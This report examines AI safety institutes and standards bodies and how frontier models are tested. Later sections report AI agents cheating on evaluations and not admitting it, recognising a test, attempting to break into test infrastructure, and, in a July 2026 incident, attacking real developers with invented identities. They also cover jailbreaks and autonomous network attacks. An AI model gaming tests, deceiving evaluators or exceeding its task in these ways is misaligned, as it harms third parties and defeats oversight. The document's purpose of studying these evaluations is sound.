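# AI safety institutes and standards bodies: how much they influence frontier AI developers

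## What are AI safety institutes and standards bodies?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. A standards body is an organisation in which experts agree on technical or management documents that companies can follow. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two institutes in November 2023, and governments in Asia, Europe and Canada soon set up their own. Standards bodies are much older, but they began forming AI committees only in 2017.

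AI safety institutes and standards bodies try to affect how a handful of companies build and release the most capable AI systems, but nearly all of them lack the power to give those companies orders. A common view is that they therefore have influence by testing models and setting the agenda, but don't affect what the companies build or release. Judging that view requires defining some terms and deciding what would count as influence.

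### Basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most generally capable of its time. A frontier developer is a company that trains these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Frontier models are soon superseded. Lionel Tarassenko told fellow members of the House of Lords that twelve months are "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*.

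An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try to get it to help with requests it is supposed to refuse. When an outside body does this before the model's release, it is called pre-deployment testing.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or acting harmfully. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers. A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these measures.

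Developers publish two kinds of documents that are important evidence. A system card is published with a particular model and describes its tests and safeguards. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when they appear. The developer writes both, so even when a system card describes an outsider's tests, it is the company's account of its own product.

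### Measuring a model and writing a standard

An AI safety institute's staff get access to a particular model, run tasks on it and report the results to the developer, ministers and sometimes the public. For example, the US institute assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The findings are specific to GLM-5.2, so they lose much of their value once Z.ai releases a successor.

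A standards committee can write a standard without examining any AI model. Engineers, company staff, officials and academics debate a text until enough of them agree on it, and it then applies to any organisation within its scope. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires things like assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and records. A bank with a credit-scoring tool can follow it as easily as OpenAI can. An auditor can check the records and issue a certificate, but the certificate doesn't show whether a given model will help someone make a pathogen. Because the standard is so general, it can stay useful through many generations of models.

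In other industries, one agency often both tests products and sets the rules for them. The Associated Press compared AI with cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The US road safety regulator crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. For AI, governments have mostly assigned testing and rule-writing to different bodies and given neither legal force.

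The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is the main organization that combines the two. The US government founded it in 1901 to look after measurement and standards. It keeps the official time with atomic clocks and has played a large part in American encryption and internet standards, as The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) recounts. Measurement and standards go together in the physical trades because a rule about the width of a bolt is useless unless two workshops can measure the bolt and get the same number. Similarly, a standard that requires an AI model to be "secure" needs an agreed way to measure security, and the people who run the tests know best which measurements are reliable.

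The US institute is part of NIST and has both duties. Its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists model evaluations alongside work on guidelines, best practices and voluntary standards. The centre assessed GLM-5.2 and also produced a general guide for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which NIST published. NIST also convenes a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations on AI measurement. It started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners and grew to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. FedScoop also reported that NIST had shared no public record of the group's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders can see little of its work up to 2026 beyond the membership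 list.

NIST is a government agency that publishes its own voluntary guidance and helps industry write standards, whereas an international standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopts a standard by a vote of its national members.

The British institute has recently moved towards this mixed role. In December 2026 the prime minister's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. Publishing a proposal falls far short of getting a committee to agree a standard, but the division of labour between safety institutes and standards bodies is less clear than it was in 2023.

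### How the institutes began, and why their names changed

The institutes date from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where governments and developers discussed the risks of frontier models. Around the time of the summit, Britain turned a temporary taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The US also announced an AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, a few days after President Biden's executive order on AI.

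Japan opened an institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre that May. The European Commission's AI Office started work the same year. South Korea and Canada launched institutes in November 2024, and France followed early in 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, often set up with British help. Several belong to an international network.

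The British and American governments then moved away from the word "safety". On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. His statement to Parliament on the same day, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), also linked the change to the economy. The government wanted a large AI industry, and Kyle argued that it could not have one without mitigating the risks.

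The American renaming had a sharper tone. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is odd because the institute's agreements with developers were voluntary. Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called it a sharp departure, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the primary role "more or less the same".

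The list of duties mostly supports FedScoop's account. The centre kept its evaluations, its voluntary agreements and its position as industry's main contact in government. But it gained two important duties, assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries and defending American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The second is advocacy, which fits awkwardly with a testing laboratory's need to look neutral.

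The centre's latest name change came from a wider order to federal agencies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump told them to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", arguing that the old term no longer captured the technology's promise, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers normally reserve that word for systems that surpass humans at everything. The order kept the existing federal definition of AI, as Space.com noted in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The description of its duties was much the same as in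 June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". From here on, this report calls the centre CAISI, whatever its name at the time.

### The main bodies, their money and their powers

Press reports disagree on how much larger UK AISI's budget is than CAISI's. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which would put the British institute's budget at roughly $80 million. AP repeated the comparison three weeks later in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which would be a little under $60 million if CAISI gets $10 million. It also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

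The official pages do not settle the matter. NIST's page on the centre states no budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was UK AISI's parent until July 2026. In its annual report, the department's top official credits the institute with more than 100 technical staff and tests of over 30 models, but gives no funding figure (DSIT, 2026). A ratio of between six and eight is probably the most anyone should claim. Either end is striking, given that most frontier developers are American.

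In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A second announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, specifies the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. CAISI is still formally part of NIST, but it has no permanent director and some of its officials now answer informally to the White House.

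The table's figures for the EU, Singapore, South Korea and Canada date from 2025 or earlier, and several come from launch announcements, so they may well be out of date. A dash means no reliable figure is available.

| Body | Type | Parent | Budget and staff | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Safety institute | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | About $60–80 million a year, inferred from press ratios; over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT | None |
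| CAISI (US) | Safety institute that also helps to write standards | NIST, Department of Commerce | $10 million a year, according to ABC News; under a third of UK AISI's staff, according to Transformer | None |
| EU AI Office | Regulator with some functions of an institute | European Commission | Over 125 staff (2025) | Can demand information and evaluate models under the EU AI Act; the Commission can fine developers |
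| Japan AI Safety Institute | Safety institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | – | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Safety institute in a university | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the host centre (2022) | None |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Safety institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | About 30 staff planned at launch (2024) | None |
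| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Safety institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years (2024) | None |
| INESIA (France) | Safety institute that links existing state bodies | Defence and security secretariat; enterprise directorate | – | None |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International standards committee | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | Members supply the experts | None; its standards are voluntary |
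| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European standards committee | CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations | Members supply the experts | None of its own; EU law can give its standards legal effect |
| ETSI | European standards organisation, originally for telecoms | Independent membership association | Members supply the experts | None of its own; EU law can give its standards legal effect |

The last column matters most here. Only the EU AI Office can compel a frontier developer to do anything. European standards can gain legal effect indirectly, as what EU law calls harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, and a product that meets the standard is then legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

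British ministers have deliberately left UK AISI without powers. Asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get a statutory basis, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as in a delicate position because calls for regulation have since grown louder. Even Burnham, who warned in late November 2026 that AI was nearing a tipping point, only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation.

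### Four kinds of influence

A body without legal powers can still matter. Its influence may be on the agenda, on what is known about a model, on the model or its safeguards, or on release. It helps to separate these because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

Agenda-setting means influencing which risks people test, discuss and regulate. There is good evidence of it when a developer or government takes up a threat, test or tool after an institute or committee has put it forward, and says where it came from. Burnham's warning is close to an ideal example. He told MPs that UK AISI believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee them, and he asked the institute to publish a letter setting out the risks. Shared concern alone is weak evidence, because ideas also pass from developers to institutes, and the developer may well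 have had the concern first. The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI.

Influence on what is known about a model means that the developer, a minister or the public learns a fact about it that they would otherwise have lacked. The evidence for this is a specific finding credited to a named tester, in an institute's own report or in a system card. By this measure, UK AISI is well ahead of its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found, and none from CAISI. The measure is imperfect because CAISI may pass on findings that nobody publishes, but outsiders cannot count those.

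A developer can publish a finding in a system card without acting on it. Testers influence a model or its safeguards only if the developer changes something, for instance by retraining the model, adding a filter or closing off a jailbreak. The best evidence is a sequence in which testers report a flaw, the developer describes a fix, and a second test shows that the attack now fails or takes far more effort. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but any number of these, including none, may have been fixed. The developer's own testers might also have caught the same flaws soon afterwards. For standards, the equivalent evidence would be a company changing a model or procedure in order to comply, rather than receiving a certificate for something it already did.

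Influence on release means affecting whether, when or to whom a developer makes a model available. Release control is stronger and means having the power to decide these things. Showing influence requires a dated delay, restriction or cancellation and a record tying it to an institute's results or a standard's requirements. Showing control requires a legal instrument, or at least a case in which the developer wanted to release a model and could not.

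A government may have control over AI releases that its safety institute lacks. In 2026 the US Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls that blocked Mythos and Fable. CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and its director had reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Yet by Transformer's account the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the evaluations seem to have mattered little. As far as anyone can tell, CAISI itself had no control over the release.

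## How does a government institute test a frontier model?

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access, so the process starts with an agreement and ends with a report to the developer. The steps are easiest to follow in the joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The model is long obsolete, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their procedure in detail, and later tests seem to follow much the same pattern.

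### The agreement

CAISI made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That made five companies, not including Meta. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the companies in those agreements, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic.

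The agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterward and other research. They also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other federal agencies can take part. The announcement omits details such as how long CAISI gets with a model, which versions the developer must supply and whether CAISI can publish what it finds.

CAISI, a small centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models not yet released. NIST did not name the models or say how many of the tests took place before release, so we can infer little from the total about how often CAISI tests a model early enough to make a difference.

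UK AISI works on the same voluntary basis. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with both institutes. UK AISI announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI's.

The institutes need a developer's agreement to test a closed model, but not an open-weight one, which anyone can download. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

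### The version that the developer supplies

Developers often give the institutes a model with weaker safeguards than the public version, or with none, because a refusal to attempt a hacking task does not show whether the model could have done it. That ability matters because someone who steals the model or finds a jailbreak would not face the same refusals.

Tests of the safeguards need the opposite setup, with every filter switched on. An institute that wants to know both what a model can do and how well the developer has protected it therefore needs two versions of the model. The o1 test covered only the model's abilities.

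The version that institutes test is also often unfinished. The early version of o1 lacked some of the safeguards planned for release, and it had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. The institutes adjusted their software to work around these faults. They warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about any other version. This is a serious limitation of pre-deployment testing because the public uses a different version from the one tested.

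*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a 2024 account of UK AISI's methods, describes three levels of testing. The lightest uses automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, including attempts to find new attacks. The most thorough level, with full teams of outside experts and sometimes trials on human volunteers, takes several weeks. UK AISI called this an ideal it was still working towards. A developer in a hurry to release may not allow enough time for the later levels, and the approach relies on the quick tests to show when a closer look is needed. The institute said it did not yet know how often they would fail to do so.

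### Choosing the tasks

UK AISI tries to work backwards from a harm. Staff map out how someone might cause, for example, a disease outbreak, and ask which obstacles an AI model could remove. If the concern is misuse by an inexperienced person, the test should use questions such a person would ask. The institute often has to use a harmless substitute task, because it would be reckless to test directly whether a model can help cause mass harm. It then has to show that success on the substitute predicts success on the harmful task, which is much harder than writing the substitute.

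For biology and chemistry, the simplest tests are sets of written questions. Another AI model marks the answers against a scheme written by experts, and human experts check the marking. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It uses them to decide where to use slower methods, such as having specialists question the model at length. The most informative method is probably an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the AI model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies are slow and expensive, so they cover only a few topics.

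By late 2025, UK AISI was reporting that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Those are mostly tests of knowledge, and a lack of knowledge is not the only barrier to making weapons. DSIT's summary of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also reports that AI systems have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not do before.

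Autonomy tests measure whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions unsupervised, particularly actions that could put it beyond human control. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* gave an early list of worrying abilities, which included a model copying itself online and deceiving people. Much of the testing uses ordinary software work. By late 2025, models could complete hour-long programming tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5% two years earlier. More recently, UK AISI has also tested what models tend to do, as well as what they can do. In April 2026, for example, it published an update on its tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

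To test safeguards, the institute's specialists try to break them and record how long it takes. DSIT reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although the testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. This time depends on the attackers as much as on the model. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a safeguard that takes an expert hours to break by hand may fail sooner under automated attack.

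Cyber tests come in two sizes. In the small ones, the model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. These tests are cheap to run, and a computer can mark them. UK AISI had 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty when it tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Real cyberattacks involve many steps across many machines, and defenders usually try to stop them. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that puzzles from public competitions were too simple and unrealistic and poorly represented defensive monitoring. The institute therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated networks of computers that a model has to work its way through.

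### Drawing out the model's full ability

A language model on its own only produces text, so to test it as an agent, the institutes run it in a software loop. The software sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a command, and the software runs it on an isolated computer and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a set limit. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a free tool it built for this purpose.

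Small faults in this software can make a capable model look incompetent. Testers therefore work hard on elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do. They rewrite prompts, add tools, bypass safeguards and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks.

For o1, the staff first ran the model on a set of practice tasks and checked the results for signs of avoidable failure. They adjusted the prompts and software, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they fixed what they could on the practice tasks and ran everything again. They kept the practice tasks separate because tuning the software on the real test questions would inflate the score.

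Even so, US AISI and UK AISI expected real users to find techniques that the testers had missed, because users have months and the institutes had only a short period of access. The institutes also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. When UK AISI later raised the cap on how much computing an agent could use, agents solved harder tasks and the field's apparent rate of progress changed, so a score is only meaningful alongside the budget used to produce it.

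### The runs and the report

Models give different answers to the same prompt, so testers repeat each task. The American institute gave o1 ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles from a public collection called Cybench, with up to 100 messages per attempt. On average, o1 succeeded in 35% of attempts, and it solved 45% of the puzzles at least once. The second number, known as Pass@10, is the better guide to what an attacker could do when failed attempts have no consequences and success is obvious.

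The American test put o1 ahead, as the best comparison model solved 35% of the puzzles at least once. The British institute ran 47 puzzles, most of them its own and unpublished. On those that a technically skilled non-specialist could solve, o1 solved 79% and the best comparison model 90%. At the next level of difficulty, the two tied at 46%. Two competent teams therefore disagreed about whether o1 was the best at the same kind of task. They used different tasks and software, and with so few tasks, chance may also have affected the results, so any claim that a model is "the strongest tested" should be read cautiously.

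Experts from the American institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-defence agency also read records of what the models had done. They commented on how realistic the puzzles were and on the model's strengths and weaknesses. Reading the records can reveal details that a score doesn't show, such as that a model understood the attack but failed because of a typing error.

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released the tested version of o1 on 5 December 2024. The public didn't see the results until the institutes published their report on 18 December. The report carried a disclaimer that nobody should take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. UK AISI had explained why two months earlier in *Early lessons*, where it judged the science too immature for outside testers to certify a system as safe.

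An institute gives the company a list of findings, not a pass or fail, and the company decides whether to fix anything, delay the release or carry on. How much the public learns varies a lot. UK AISI has published detailed results for several leading models, whereas most outsiders know little about CAISI's 40-odd evaluations beyond how many there have been.

### Two simulated networks

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After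 Mythos Test*.

A month later the institute tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos, a version saved later in its development. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

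The range was an easy target in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common security tools, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

UK AISI built Zero Energy, which it reported on in December 2026, to try to answer that harder question. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike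 The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted route to success, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

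UK AISI attached a long list of caveats:

- OpenAI's safeguards were off.
- The network had automated protection software, but no security team to respond to alerts.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The computers lacked the security updates released from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users, which is unusual for a company today.
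- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

The last of these matters most. The models had no login details, but they effectively started inside the network, so the results are weak evidence of whether they could have broken in from outside. UK AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. But the mistake probably doesn't explain the gap between the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed.

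The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without help. Many real networks are in a worse state than the simulated one. But he did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

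### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten attempts looks like a success rate of 30%, but a coin that lands heads three times in ten may still be fair. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the rate is. The Wilson interval suits small samples like these. For a share of successes p in n runs, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this comes to (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. In other words, the result fits a model that succeeds one time in nine about as well as it fits one that succeeds more often than not. The same calculation for the other results gives:

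| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Later Mythos checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Cooling Tower | Later Mythos checkpoint, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

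The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap a great deal. If both were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more successes would occur by chance more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The newer checkpoint may well have been better, as its success on Cooling Tower suggests, but the jump from three to six is weak evidence of that. The Zero Energy results are much more reliable, because 12 out of 12 and 11 out of 11 are unlikely to happen by chance.

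Ten runs are enough to show that something is possible. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves a lower bound on what a system can do. One complete run through The Last Ones would have shown that Mythos Preview could do it. Failure proves far less, because a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 28% by the same formula, and better software or a bigger budget might raise that further.

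The exact success rate may not matter much for security. Even at the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have about a 69% chance of at least one success. The rate matters more when a failed attempt alerts the defenders, which these test ranges don't simulate.

More runs would narrow the intervals. Thirty successes in a hundred runs would give an interval of 22–40%. At $168 each, a hundred runs of Zero Energy would cost roughly $17,000, which a national laboratory could afford. Time is probably the bigger constraint, since each run takes most of a day and somebody then has to check what the model did.

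No number of runs on the range would show whether the models could succeed on real networks. UK AISI stressed that the Zero Energy results showed the models' minimum ability, but that minimum applies only to the conditions of the test. A live company with security staff working overnight might still stop a model with that ability.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

Checking what the model did has become more important because models often break the rules. In July 2026 UK AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models on its cyber puzzles. The study counted an action as cheating if it was outside the scope of the task or against the rules, and the model took it as a shortcut to the goal. Examples include searching the internet for the solution and attacking the testing software instead of the intended target. The label does not imply that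 the model intended to deceive.

The institute ran each of five models 475 times and used another AI model to review the records. All five cheated in some runs without being prompted to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are minimum figures, because the automated reviewer misses some cases.

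With 475 runs, the intervals for the cheating rate are narrow enough to compare models. GPT-5.4's is about 11.3–17.5% and Mythos Preview's is about 5.7–10.6%, so the difference between them seems real. UK AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and it suspects that the details of each company's training matter more.

Asking the models about their cheating afterwards did not help much, because they did not consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Models often cheated without mentioning it there, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

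Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI's staff read the test records by hand before publishing any capability result, and as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated any of these results. This checking takes time, which is already short before a release. Cheating did, however, significantly affect the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that also evaluates frontier models.

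A related worry is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. It might follow the rules more carefully than in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly to appear harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. An agent can sometimes work out where it is being run. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into an isolated environment on its research platform and took some steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This does not show that a model has fooled the institute by sandbagging. It does mean that a reassuring result about a model's behaviour deserves less trust than a result showing that it can complete a difficult task, because a model cannot complete such a task without the ability to do so.

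### The July 2026 incident

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as part of the test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in one of the institute's cyber evaluations took action against real people and organisations on the internet between 25 and 28 July 2026.

The institute was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

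In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several false identities to persuade the reviewer to approve it. The reviewer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because somebody was alert.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent knew that its targets were real. In its written reasoning, it judged that the website it was using was probably "genuinely real", but it appears to have decided that the developers it was dealing with were part of the exercise, iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

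UK AISI accepted much of the blame. Errors in some task instructions made it appear to agents that there was no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. Staff were not watching the runs live, and general security monitoring detected the problem only when unusual data left the system. UK AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had been too slow to reconsider. The instruction errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

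The institute has made set-up errors more than once. The cheating study describes an earlier task that was mistakenly made impossible to solve, in which a model tried to break into the institute's own testing systems. Zero Energy later had its misplaced starting point. These systems are hard to build, and the institute deserves credit for disclosing the errors, but a government laboratory's results need checking like anyone else's.

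The incident also complicates the statistics, because the Wilson interval assumes that all runs are independent and some of these were not. One agent left messages and account details in public, and other agents on the same task later found and used them.

Within about an hour of the alert, UK AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It stopped all related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then planned tighter control of internet access, live monitoring that could block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task had a legitimate solution. It also planned an independent review by METR.

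On 28 September the institute published a follow-up test, this time in simulation, and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 1 October UK AISI reported that it had made security changes to its frontier evaluations and that some work remained. An analysis of the causes of Mythos 5's behaviour followed on 23 October.

By the time of Zero Energy, the institute was running its hardest cyber test without internet access, as Mathur notes. This protects the public but denies the models a resource that any real attacker would have, so they may be capable of more than they showed.

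## What have developers changed after these tests?

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products and how they had responded. These posts are probably still the most detailed public evidence that the institutes' findings lead to fixes. The evidence from 2026 has more detail about what models can do but less about what developers changed.

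### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer and browse the web for a user. CAISI staff got early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version.

CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged into. The staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then built an attack that got past those protections about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

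This is among the best public evidence of an institute's influence. OpenAI names the finder, describes the harm and gives the repair time. It had already released the product, so its own testers had presumably missed the flaws. However, OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI. It probably repaired the software around the model, since a company is unlikely to retrain and check a large model in a day.

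### Biological safeguards at OpenAI

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and broader. In May 2025 its staff began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. They continued through the release of both products that summer.

OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI models that OpenAI uses as monitors, which helped it see why an attack had failed. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again.

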